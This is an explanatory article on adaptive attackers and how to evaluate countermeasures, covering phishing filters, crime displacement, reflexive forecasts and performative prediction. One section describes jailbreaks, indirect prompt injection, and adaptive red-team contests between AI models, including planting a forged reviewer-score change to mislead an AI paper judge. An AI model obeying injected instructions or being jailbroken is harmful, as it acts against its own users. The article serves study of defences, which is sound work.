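# Adaptive Adversaries and the Evaluation of Safety Countermeasures

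## How a countermeasure and its attackers form a feedback loop

A countermeasure is any step taken to prevent or reduce attacks, abuse or misuse. Examples include spam filters, bicycle locks, limits on card payments and the training that makes an AI model refuse to help build a weapon. An adaptive adversary is an attacker whose behaviour depends on the countermeasure, or a population of attackers whose habits or membership shift in response to it. When the defender observes the changed behaviour and alters the countermeasure because of it, the two sides form a feedback loop.

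Criminologists have studied such loops in burglary and card fraud, and computer scientists have studied them in spam, malware and, more recently, AI systems. The loop makes countermeasures hard to evaluate, because how well one performs against past attacks may be a poor guide to how it will perform against future ones. Most machine learning does not face this problem in the same form. People who use a search engine are generally happy for it to learn what they are looking for, whereas phishers, who send fake messages to steal passwords, do not want a filter to learn to recognize those messages.

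### Once round the loop

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, divides the loop into four phases. In Attack, the attacker operates unnoticed. In Detect, the defender has spotted the attack but is still preparing a response, for instance by training a new model. In Defense, the response works, and the attacker may not know it yet. Mutate begins when the attacker finds out and starts looking for a way around the response. The paper counts Mutate among the phases that the defender controls because the old attack no longer works while the attacker searches for a new one. The defender therefore tries to shorten Attack and Detect and to lengthen Defense and Mutate.

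In one case at Facebook, phishers hijacked accounts and sent messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of each victim's friends. Facebook filtered the messages by wording and volume. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and varied the channels they used. Facebook then used signals that were harder to disguise: users' spam reports, the internet addresses the messages came from, and the odd formatting. To get around the address checks, the phishers needed botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world, which cost much more than altering the text. That ended the attack, though similar ones continued.

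Attackers can only respond to what they notice or guess. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps*, a manual for police analysts, explains that a preventive measure's effect depends on how offenders perceive it. Offenders may carry on as before under covert enforcement because they do not know their risk has increased. Crime can also fall before a measure starts if offenders believe it is already in place. Facebook made use of a similar gap between fact and belief by leaving phishing messages in the account visible to a suspected phisher while hiding them from the intended victims. This defence lasted longer when the phisher was slower to notice it.

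The defender also has only partial information. Facebook learned about attacks from its own classifiers, from users' spam reports, and from less direct signs such as deleted posts and rejected friend requests. An attack that the classifiers miss and no user reacts to leaves hardly any trace.

The defender then updates the countermeasure, trading off false positives (legitimate messages, users or requests treated as attacks) against false negatives (attacks let through). Waiting for a more accurate model reduces errors per decision but gives the attack time to spread. Stein and colleagues preferred a 2% false-positive rate today, with an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it would affect 100,000.

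Attackers can target the update itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes several large efforts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which Google continuously updated on newly received mail. Attackers sent millions of emails meant to skew the filter's training so that later malicious messages would get through.

Loops run at very different speeds. Facebook's engineers detected one phishing campaign in its eighth hour, while the loop in British card fraud took years. In the mid-1990s the police, the Home Office and card issuers made shops seek authorisation for smaller payments and sent new cards by safer post, and losses fell markedly. They later climbed again, mainly through counterfeit cards and purchases made without presenting a card. Some loops more or less stop, so an endless arms race is possible but not inevitable. The policing manual cites the criminologist Neal Shover's view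 that technology brought a lasting respite from safecracking.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a day and its filter catches 95% of them, so 50 pass. Some attackers then discover a form of attack that the filter catches only 10% of the time, and 400 of the daily attacks now take this form. The filter still catches 95% of the other 600, missing 30, but it misses 360 of the 400 new ones. In total, 390 attacks now pass each day, nearly eight times as many as before.

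The number of attacks has not changed, but the defender's log records only those that were caught, which have fallen from 950 to 610. A careless reader could mistake this 36% fall in catches for a fall in attacks.

The number of catches is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that the filter catches, and the log records neither of these. The 610 catches could reflect 1,000 attacks at a catch rate of 61%, or about 642 attacks at the old rate of 95%. Several different events could have produced those 642 attacks.

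| What changed | Attacks reaching the filter | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 40% of attacks take a new form | 1,000 | 610 | 390 |
| Some attackers give up | 642 | 610 | 32 |
| Some attackers move to another service | 642 | 610 | 32 here, plus 358 attacks elsewhere |
| A seasonal lull | 642 | 610 | 32 |

A defender who sees only the attacks that were caught cannot tell the last four rows apart, even though they call for different decisions. A new form of attack calls for an urgent update. No action is needed during a lull, but defenders should not credit the filter for it.

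### Four changes that look alike

In machine learning, "concept drift" is any change over time in the process that generates the data. Some drift would happen even without a countermeasure. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) separates performative drift, which the deployed model causes, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm for either kind but cannot distinguish them. The changes in British card losses probably reflect both. Internet shopping would have grown whatever the banks did, and it gave fraudsters an opportunity that the new rules at shop tills did not cover.

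Individual attackers also learn, as the phisher adding punctuation and the 400 altered attacks in the example illustrate. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three marks of such drift: only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it is meant to defeat that classifier. The first mark is the easiest to check. If legitimate traffic has shifted in the same way over the same weeks, a holiday or a redesigned website is a likelier explanation than an adapting attacker. The check is far from conclusive, since an attacker may well time an attack for the holiday.

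A filter's catch rate can fall because the mix of attackers has changed, even if no attacker has learned anything. Suppose that the original 1,000 attacks consisted of 900 crude ones, of which the filter caught 99%, and 100 skilled ones, of which it caught 59%, for the same total of 950 catches. If two thirds of the crude attackers now give up, 300 crude and 100 skilled attacks remain, and the filter catches 356 of the 400. Its catch rate has dropped from 95% to 89%, as it might if attackers had become better at evasion, but the remaining attackers behave exactly as before, and 44 attacks get through instead of 50. Newcomers can also change the mix. According to the policing manual, long-term adaptation can occur because the original offenders slowly find new methods or because new offenders arrive to exploit new opportunities.

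Displacement is the movement of attacks elsewhere. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police forces, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of offence. Some lists add a change of offender, which Guerette treats separately as replacement. The categories overlap somewhat, since learning a new method also counts as tactical displacement. For someone running a filter, knowing whether attacks still reach it is more useful than knowing their category. A better filter can catch attacks that still reach it, but if they have moved to another service, the defender's own figures improve while the total harm may not fall.

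Countermeasures do not always displace crime. A review by Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of 572 examinations. In 27%, it found the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell beyond what the measure covered.

A count of catches is not enough to tell these changes apart. Following the same accounts over time helps to separate learning from departures, and figures from neighbouring services can reveal displacement. Patterns in the data sometimes also hint at the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) finds that drifts with different causes leave different patterns in simulated data streams. One kind lowers a model's accuracy without changing the distribution of its inputs, so monitoring only the inputs would miss it.

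Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment. For part of the traffic, they replace the model's decisions with an arbitrary pattern of labels, swap the labels at fixed intervals, and check whether the traffic thins out or thickens in step with the swaps. If it does, the decisions are driving the change. In their tests, mostly on artificial data, longer intervals made real effects easier to detect, and the method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of the runs with no such effect. A security team using this method would have to deliberately let through some attacks it could recognise. Applying the pattern to less of the traffic would let fewer attacks through, but it would also weaken the test.

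### The same loop around AI models

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters on their inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, so that the model gives help it should have refused. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its own user. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct" for instructions that the attacker types in as the user. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can follow instructions in text that it should treat only as data.

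A red team is a group of people or a program that attacks a system, at the request of its owner or an evaluator, to find its weaknesses. The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between the two matters because an attacker who may try fifteen times on each task can have a low rate per attempt but a high rate per task.

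According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. They update their models as new vulnerabilities are discovered, and attackers look for others, in what the report calls a "cat and mouse" game. The report describes the success rate of attacks as falling but still relatively high.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and real use

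A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence under test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), first plainly and then disguised with known types of jailbreak. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Each attack was a single prompt, and no attacker could revise a prompt after a refusal. The fixed design is useful because every model faces the same attacks and a later test can repeat them.

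Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. They may be robust, or they may have refused because the disguised requests looked like jailbreaks, which would be little help against an unfamiliar one. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". As a filter, such a system would have no false negatives but a great many false positives.

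In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three commercial models attack one another and themselves in 945 contests over 21 tasks. In one task, the attacker could plant a forged change to a reviewer's score in an author's reply, hoping the model judging the paper would accept it. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round alone, depending on the defending model, and in 7.9% to 16.8% within fifteen rounds.

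An attacker who learned nothing would probably still do better with fifteen tries than with one, so that comparison alone does not show adaptation. In a smaller experiment on three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker fifteen attempts but let only some see their earlier attempts and the replies. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. Three tasks is a small sample, but the gap is hard to attribute to luck. Why static tests fail, and how badly, depends heavily on the defence.

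A test can be adaptive or static whether it takes place before or after release. Before release, the evaluator chooses the attackers and users, whereas after release people take on those roles by their own choice. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, points out that benchmarks usually rely on fixed samples and frozen settings, while users, social norms and adversaries keep changing around a deployed system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) accepts that tests before release catch certain classes of failure but argues that they cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social settings. However, evidence from use arrives after some of the harm has occurred, and many of its statistics depend on what the defender detects.

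Ordinary users can also surprise a countermeasure's developers. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers. Before launch, its developers compared the tool's automatic content checks with human judgements on existing lessons and took part in several red-teaming exercises. After launch, they tested the checks again on 45,000 lessons that users had created. The difficult cases included lessons on events more recent than the underlying model's training data, such as the 2024 American election, and lessons on subjects that schools teach but the national curriculum omits.

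## Reflexivity in predictions, rules and measurements

A prediction, rule or measurement is reflexive if it changes the behaviour it is about. A spam filter predicts which messages are spam, applies a rule to them and counts what it catches, and any of these may lead spammers to change what they send. Economists and sociologists debated reflexive forecasts long before spam filters existed. They mostly wanted to know whether forecasters can allow for people's reactions to a forecast.

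### Prophecies that make themselves true or false

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). He thought forecasts of natural events did not have this effect.

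The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) drew the same contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but a rumour about a bank can affect the bank. In Merton's invented example, a solvent bank collapses in 1932 because its depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. A self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and provokes behaviour that makes it true, so whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof.

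Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, could hardly refuse work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black members. The exclusion had helped produce the strikebreaking used to justify it, but this became visible only where unions dropped the rule. Defenders can be in a similar position because their defence partly determines which attacks they see.

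Merton mentioned the opposite case in a footnote: a "suicidal prophecy" changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. In the standard example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat, farmers plant something else, and the glut never arrives. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, proposes that in such cases the theory's predictions must have been true before the people concerned believed them and false afterwards, and the reaction to the belief must have made them false. Comparing before and after is easy if the records exist, but showing that the reaction was the cause is harder because other things may have changed in the meantime.

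### Whether a public forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's argument seems to lead to an endless regress. If a forecaster corrects a forecast for people's reaction and publishes the new version, people react to that too, so it needs another correction, and so on. In 1954 two papers offered a solution, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election polls.

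Suppose that the police publish a forecast of next month's burglaries, and that residents lock up more carefully when the forecast is higher. A forecast of F burglaries leads to 120 − 0.5F actual ones. If the police forecast 120, there would be 60 burglaries, and if they forecast 60, there would be 90. But if they forecast 80, there would be 80, so the forecast would be correct even though residents reacted to it.

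In general, let R be the function that gives the outcome for each possible forecast. A correct public forecast is a value y for which R(y) = y. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one exists if the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Simon's version of the proof uses a square and its rising diagonal. Any line drawn from the left side to the right side without leaving the square or lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, and every point where it does is a correct forecast.

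The theorem does not provide a method for finding this value. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had read it as describing a series of corrected forecasts that gradually converges on the correct value. Such a series can converge. In the burglary example, it would run 120, 60, 90, 75 and so on, approaching 80. But if residents reacted twice as strongly, so that a forecast of F led to 120 − F burglaries, the series would alternate between 120 and 0 forever, although a forecast of 60 would still be correct.

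The forecaster has to know R to find the correct forecast directly. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far the public will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster discovers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

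Other critics attacked the assumption of continuity. Harel explains that in an election with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, and that voters tend to round the polls they read. Shoppers may also react quite differently to $39.99 and $40. A correct forecast may still exist in such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Why reactions in security tend to defeat the prediction

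Harel distinguishes three kinds of self-defeating reaction. A weak reaction is predictable, and the people reacting don't want to prove the forecast wrong, as with the wheat farmers. A strong reaction is unpredictable because someone responds creatively, as when an engineer invents a way to deflect an asteroid after astronomers predict its impact. In a vicious reaction, the people reacting want the prediction to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first. No correct public prediction is possible in such a case, but they doubted that it had much practical importance.

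Self-defeating predictions are the norm in security. A filter's verdict on a message is a prediction, and a phisher gains when it is wrong. The phisher also acts after the filter is in place, and can often send many test messages to see which get through. Self-fulfilling predictions are common where people gain by acting as forecast, as depositors do when they fear a bank run, but attackers rarely gain by doing what a filter predicts.

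Unlike turning over a coin, evading a countermeasure can take considerable effort. The phishers who attacked Facebook eventually needed botnets to disguise where their messages came from. Defenders can also hide whether they have blocked an attack, as Facebook did by leaving blocked messages visible to the phisher who had sent them.

Predictability also depends on what the defender is predicting. A phisher wants a particular message to get through and has little reason to care whether a forecast of next month's phishing total is right. The total may therefore respond gradually and predictably to a defence, even while the filter keeps misclassifying individual messages. Palacio-Vera's model supports this, at least by analogy. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy, and "trackers", who copy what they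 expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Correct public forecasts are possible mainly in groups with a significant share of hermits, whose reactions push the group back towards a stable balance.

Self-fulfilling beliefs occur in security, as when crime falls because offenders wrongly think a measure is already in place. A false belief can also do harm. Suppose a service believes that new accounts are mostly abusive, although only 100 in every 1,000 are. It imposes checks so tiresome that half of the 900 honest newcomers give up, while all 100 abusers persist. The abusive share rises from 10% to 18%, which gives the service better grounds for its suspicion.

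### When a regularity becomes a rule or a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, which had relied on past relationships between the money supply and interest rates. His observation, now known as Goodhart's law, also applies to filters. Suppose nearly every account sending more than 200 messages an hour belongs to a phisher. If the service blocks accounts at that limit, phishers can spread their messages over more accounts, and volume no longer distinguishes them from other users.

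A more popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In this case, the people who react may be the defenders. If managers reward a moderation team for the number of items it removes, the team can raise that number by removing harmless items, even if attackers haven't changed their behavior.

Robert Lucas turned a similar observation into a criticism of economic models in 1976. Economists were using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. But people had made their past decisions while expecting the old policy, so the relationships themselves could change with the policy. A common illustration is Fort Knox, where the US government keeps gold. Nobody has robbed it, so past data show no connection between the number of guards and the number of robberies. That doesn't mean the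 guards are unnecessary, since they may be the reason nobody has robbed it. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they are able to do, in the hope that these stay the same when the policy changes. For attackers, that would mean modelling what they stand to gain and lose instead of extrapolating from their past attacks.

The investor George Soros, who popularised the word "reflexivity" in finance, was less optimistic that such a process settles down. In his account, investors' beliefs move prices and prices in turn change beliefs, so a market can move further and further from balance before it crashes. Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a balance can exist, but Soros argued that people may not be heading towards it.

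### Can knowledge about attackers accumulate?

If regularities collapse when someone acts on them, security research might never build up lasting knowledge the way physics does. American institutions have wanted it to. *Science of Security* (Van Oorschot, 2018) lists a 2008 effort sponsored by the National Security Agency, a 2010 report by JASON (a group of scientists who advise the US government), and a 2017 National Academies study.

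In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot compared this movement with the history and philosophy of science. They found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security and no consensus on what a science of security should look like. They also found that security researchers made little use of practices long accepted in other sciences.

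Spring, Moore and Pym, in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), consider the process already scientific and ask instead why its results are unsatisfactory. They reply to five complaints, including that security has no laws of nature and that its researchers cannot run proper experiments. They argue that many of these complaints presume the views of logical empiricism, a school of philosophy that later scholars largely revised or rejected. Biologists, for example, explain a great deal through mechanisms without having many universal laws. The two papers' conclusions are more similar than their titles suggest, since both include that the field's results are unsatisfactory.

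A field can be a science even if its subject reacts to its predictions. Harel gives the example of the snow leopard, which many scientists once expected to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups responded to the warning, and by 2017 the species was no longer officially endangered. The prediction failed, but what zoologists knew about snow leopards was still true and presumably helped to save them, so the failure doesn't show that zoology is impossible.

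Similarly, a list of this year's phishing phrases will soon be out of date, but knowledge of how much money and effort phishers need to change their wording or their network may last longer. Harel's strong reaction is the harder problem. If an attacker invents a method nobody has thought of, past data cannot show how attackers will use it. So knowledge about attackers can probably accumulate when they choose among known options, but less reliably when they invent new ones.

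### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020) brought reflexivity into the mathematics of machine learning. The usual theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, which deploying the model does not change. The paper replaced it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. For a spam filter, D(θ) would describe the mail that arrives once spammers have reacted to those settings.

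Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or cost of errors, that a model with settings θ incurs on a piece of data z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own deployment. A defender can test for stability by checking whether another model would do better on the present data, but testing for optimality requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that it would itself produce, which the defender has usually never seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

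Retraining is the usual response to changing data. The defender deploys a model, collects new data, fits the best model to them and deploys that. If this process settles, it settles at a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will do so under a condition that involves three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around.
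- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as the settings vary. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined lowest point that does not move far when the data change.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. Roughly, a change in the settings shifts the data, which in turn moves the best settings, and the process settles if each move is smaller than the one before. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each of the three assumptions is necessary by finding cases in which retraining without it never settles.

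### Retraining that ignores deterrence

Suppose a service receives A attacks a day and blocks a share d of them. Its daily loss is A(1 − d) + 100d². The first term counts the attacks that get through. The second measures the harm from blocking, mostly from legitimate messages blocked by mistake, and it rises faster as the filter becomes stricter. Stricter filtering also deters some attackers, so that A = 100(1 − 0.5d).

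A defender who retrains on the latest data treats the number of attacks, A, as fixed, so the loss is lowest at d = A/200. With no blocking there are 100 attacks, so the first retraining gives d = 0.5. Attacks then fall to 75, which makes that setting look too strict, and the next retraining lowers d to 0.375.

| Share blocked | Attacks that follow | Attacks that get through | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
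| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.375 | 81.25 | 50.8 | 64.8 |
| 0.406 | 79.7 | 47.3 | 63.8 |
| 0.4 (stable point) | 80 | 48 | 64 |

The process converges to 0.4. At that level there are 80 attacks a day, and 80/200 is again 0.4, so retraining changes nothing.

It is not the best level, however. Substituting the formula for A into the loss gives a performative risk of 100 − 150d + 150d², which is lowest at d = 0.5, where the loss is 62.5 instead of 64. The first retraining happened to set d to this optimum, but the second lowered it to 0.375. The defender was seeing 75 attacks a day and expected the change to reduce the loss to 60.9. But the weaker filter attracted more attacks, and the loss rose to 64.8.

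The defender overlooks deterrence. At the stable point, blocking one more percentage point of attacks would stop 0.8 existing attacks a day and add about the same amount to the burden of blocking, so the defender sees no reason to change. But it would also deter half an attack a day, and since 60% of attacks get through, that would prevent another 0.3 successful attacks a day.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing performative risk. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 would worsen the fit, raising the loss on the present 80 attacks from 64 to 65, but the fall to 75 attacks then lowers it by 2.5, to 62.5. Retraining reduces loss only through learning, so it never makes this change.

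A rise in d from 0 to 1 would reduce attacks by 50, so ε = 50. The curvature of the loss in d is 200, so γ = 200. One extra attack changes the slope of the loss by 1, so β = 1. Since ε is less than γ/β, which is 200, the convergence condition holds. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance between d and 0.4 to a quarter of its previous value, from 0.4 to 0.1 to 0.025.

These figures use the version of the theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, where β covers only changes in the data. In the original version, β also covers changes in the settings, so it is at least 200 here and the condition fails. If the defender counts attacks in hundreds, ε becomes 0.5 and the original condition holds as well. Failing the condition therefore does not prove that retraining will go wrong.

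Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal points cannot be far apart when the data respond weakly and the loss is sharply curved. Their bound on the distance is loose in this example, at 0.5 when the actual distance is 0.1.

### Attackers who switch abruptly

The condition depends on attackers responding gradually. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 daily attacks come from one group, which leaves as soon as the service blocks 40% or more of attacks and returns when it blocks less. The service then faces 100 attacks a day when d is below 0.4 and 40 when d is 0.4 or higher.

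The defender first retrains on 100 attacks a day and sets the blocking level d to 0.5, which drives the group away. With only 40 attacks a day, the best level appears to be 0.2, so the defender relaxes the filter and the group comes back. The filter never reaches a stable point and alternates between 0.5, with a loss of 45, and 0.2, with a loss of 84. The optimum is to hold d at 0.4, which is just strict enough to keep the group away and gives a loss of 40. But a defender who retrains will not stay there, because the group's attacks, which would justify the strict setting, have stopped.

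This case violates the assumption that the data respond smoothly to the settings. The loss is still smooth, with the same β and γ as before. Between d = 0.399 and d = 0.4 the number of attacks falls by 60, a rate of 60,000 per unit of d, and the rate grows without limit as the gap narrows, so no finite ε satisfies the assumption. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version of the same problem, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon also had to exclude this discontinuity.

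If attackers give up at different levels of blocking, the number of attacks falls gradually instead of all at once. When the same 60 attacks disappear evenly as blocking rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a stable point exists at 0.38. Retraining from zero still doesn't reach it and alternates between 0.5 and 0.2, because ε is now 300 and the limit is 200. To meet the condition, the departures would have to be spread over a range more than 0.3 wide. Repeated correction similarly failed to reach the correct burglary forecast of 60.

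### Populations with memory

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier deployments. But attackers may take time to notice a change, and some keep using tools built for an older filter. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one of its examples, some groups respond at once, while others are still reacting to a model from several rounds ago.

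Memory in the population can prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues describe a case in which retraining multiplies each change in the model by ε if the population has no memory and by 2ε if it does. With ε = 0.6, successive changes shrink by 40% a round without memory and grow by 20% a round with it. Their general condition accordingly requires ε to be below γ/(γ + β), which is stricter than the original limit of γ/β.

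In that case the model and the memory act in the same direction. Deterrence acts in the opposite direction, and a slow response can then dampen the swings. Suppose that in the first example, with gradual deterrence, attack volume moves only halfway towards its new level each round. Retraining then gives settings of 0.5, 0.4375, 0.414 and 0.405, which approach 0.4 from above, more slowly than before but without the swings. A defender who judged the 0.5 setting after one round would see 87.5 attacks a day and underestimate the deterrence, because keeping the filter at 0.5 would eventually reduce attacks to 75 a day.

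Brown and colleagues also study a defender who waits until the population has finished adapting to each model before retraining. When groups respond at different speeds, this takes about as many rounds as constant retraining but requires fewer retrainings. The drawback for a security team is that an outdated filter stays in use while attackers adapt to it.

### Retraining under strong feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models that strongly influence their data. It divides the outcome into a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a feedback term equal to the model's prediction times a number b. Predictions tend to be self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-defeating when b is negative. Ordinary retraining converges only if b lies between −1 and 1.

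One remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining converges whenever the size of b is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it converge under feedback of any strength. Another remedy is to rescale the model after each round and keep only the ranking it produces. Hardt proves that this recovers the stable signal however strong the feedback is, but only if the feedback is positive, as on a video site where prominent videos attract more viewers. It therefore helps little against attackers who do the opposite of what a filter predicts.

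Regularisation can also stop the swings caused by negative feedback, but it can increase the true loss. In the example where attackers leave between 0.3 and 0.5, the filter settles at 0.25 if the defender doubles the penalty on blocking when retraining. All 100 attacks then continue, and the true loss is 81.25 a day, compared with an average of 64.5 when the filter was swinging back and forth.

Hardt also shows that two updates are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the example with gradual deterrence, the first retraining raised d by 0.5 and the second lowered it by 0.125. The ratio of the two changes is −0.25, which is b, and the defender can use it to calculate the stable point of 0.4 without further retraining. In the same two rounds, attacks fell from 100 to 75 when blocking rose to 0.5. A defender who assumes this relationship is linear can also calculate the optimum.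 Hardt notes that successive changes no longer isolate the feedback when the environment itself is shifting. For example, if a seasonal lull began between the updates, the ratio would reflect both the lull and the attackers' reaction.

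## How attackers choose between evading, moving and stopping

In performative prediction, a distribution map gives the attacks that follow each setting of a defence, but it does not explain why attackers respond that way. Economics and much of criminology usually explain it by saying that attackers compare what they would gain and lose from each option and choose the best one. Few attackers calculate this explicitly. They judge quickly, from experience and with poor information, and they make mistakes. The comparison still helps defenders distinguish measures that should make attackers give up from measures that only send them elsewhere.

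### Comparing net gains

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, each attempt costs 10, and half of all attempts succeed. An attempt then brings an average net gain of 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. A new defence cuts the success rate to 10%, which leaves the attacker with four options:

- Carrying on as before brings 10 − 10 = 0.
- Evading the defence costs 20 more per attempt and restores a success rate of 40%, for a net gain of 40 − 30 = 10.
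- Moving to another target costs 10 more and succeeds 35% of the time, for a net gain of 35 − 20 = 15.
- Stopping brings 0.

The attacker moves to the second target. If its owner then hardens it so that only 20% of attempts succeed, the net gain from moving falls to 20 − 20 = 0. The attacker then returns to the first target and evades its defence for a net gain of 10.

Hardening the second target made the attacker worse off, but it also raised the share of attempts that succeed from 35% to 40%. Total harm rises if the attacker makes as many attempts as before, but falls if a fixed budget limits the number of attempts. A budget of 300 pays for 15 attempts on the second target, of which about 5 succeed, or 10 disguised attempts on the first, of which 4 succeed.

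Defenders who know these figures can work out the attacker's best reply to each policy before choosing one. The table also includes a measure that adds 15 to the cost of each evasion attempt.

| Measures in place | Carry on | Evade | Move | Attacker's choice | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | not needed | 15 | Carries on | 50% |
| Defence at the first target | 0 | 10 | 15 | Moves | 35% |
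| The same, with the second target hardened | 0 | 10 | 0 | Evades | 40% |
| The same, with costlier evasion instead | 0 | −5 | 15 | Moves | 35% |
| All three | 0 | −5 | 0 | Has nothing to gain | none if the attacker stops |

Neither of the two extra measures lowers the success rate by itself, because each blocks one of the attacker's alternatives but leaves the other open. A defender who tested them one at a time would probably drop both.

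Attackers also differ in the value, V, that they place on a success. Before the defence, an attempt was worthwhile for anyone with a V above 20. With only the first target defended, attackers with a V between 20 and about 57 stop, those between about 57 and 200 move to the other target, and those above 200 try to evade the defence.

Criminologists describe a similar pattern. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals are more likely than opportunists to seek out new targets or learn new methods, and people who steal to pay for drugs tend to switch to other crimes that will fund their drug use. After street closures and heavy policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had done the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up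 when it became harder and riskier. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing an offence.

### The price of a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) builds this kind of comparison into a spam filter. The filter gives each feature of a message a weight, adds up the weights to get a score, and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. The spammer incurs a penalty for changing each feature and a gain if the message gets through. The spammer's best reply is to find the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the score down to the threshold, and to make them only if that penalty is less than the gain. The penalty can include damage to the message, since an advertisement that is disguised too thoroughly stops selling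 anything.

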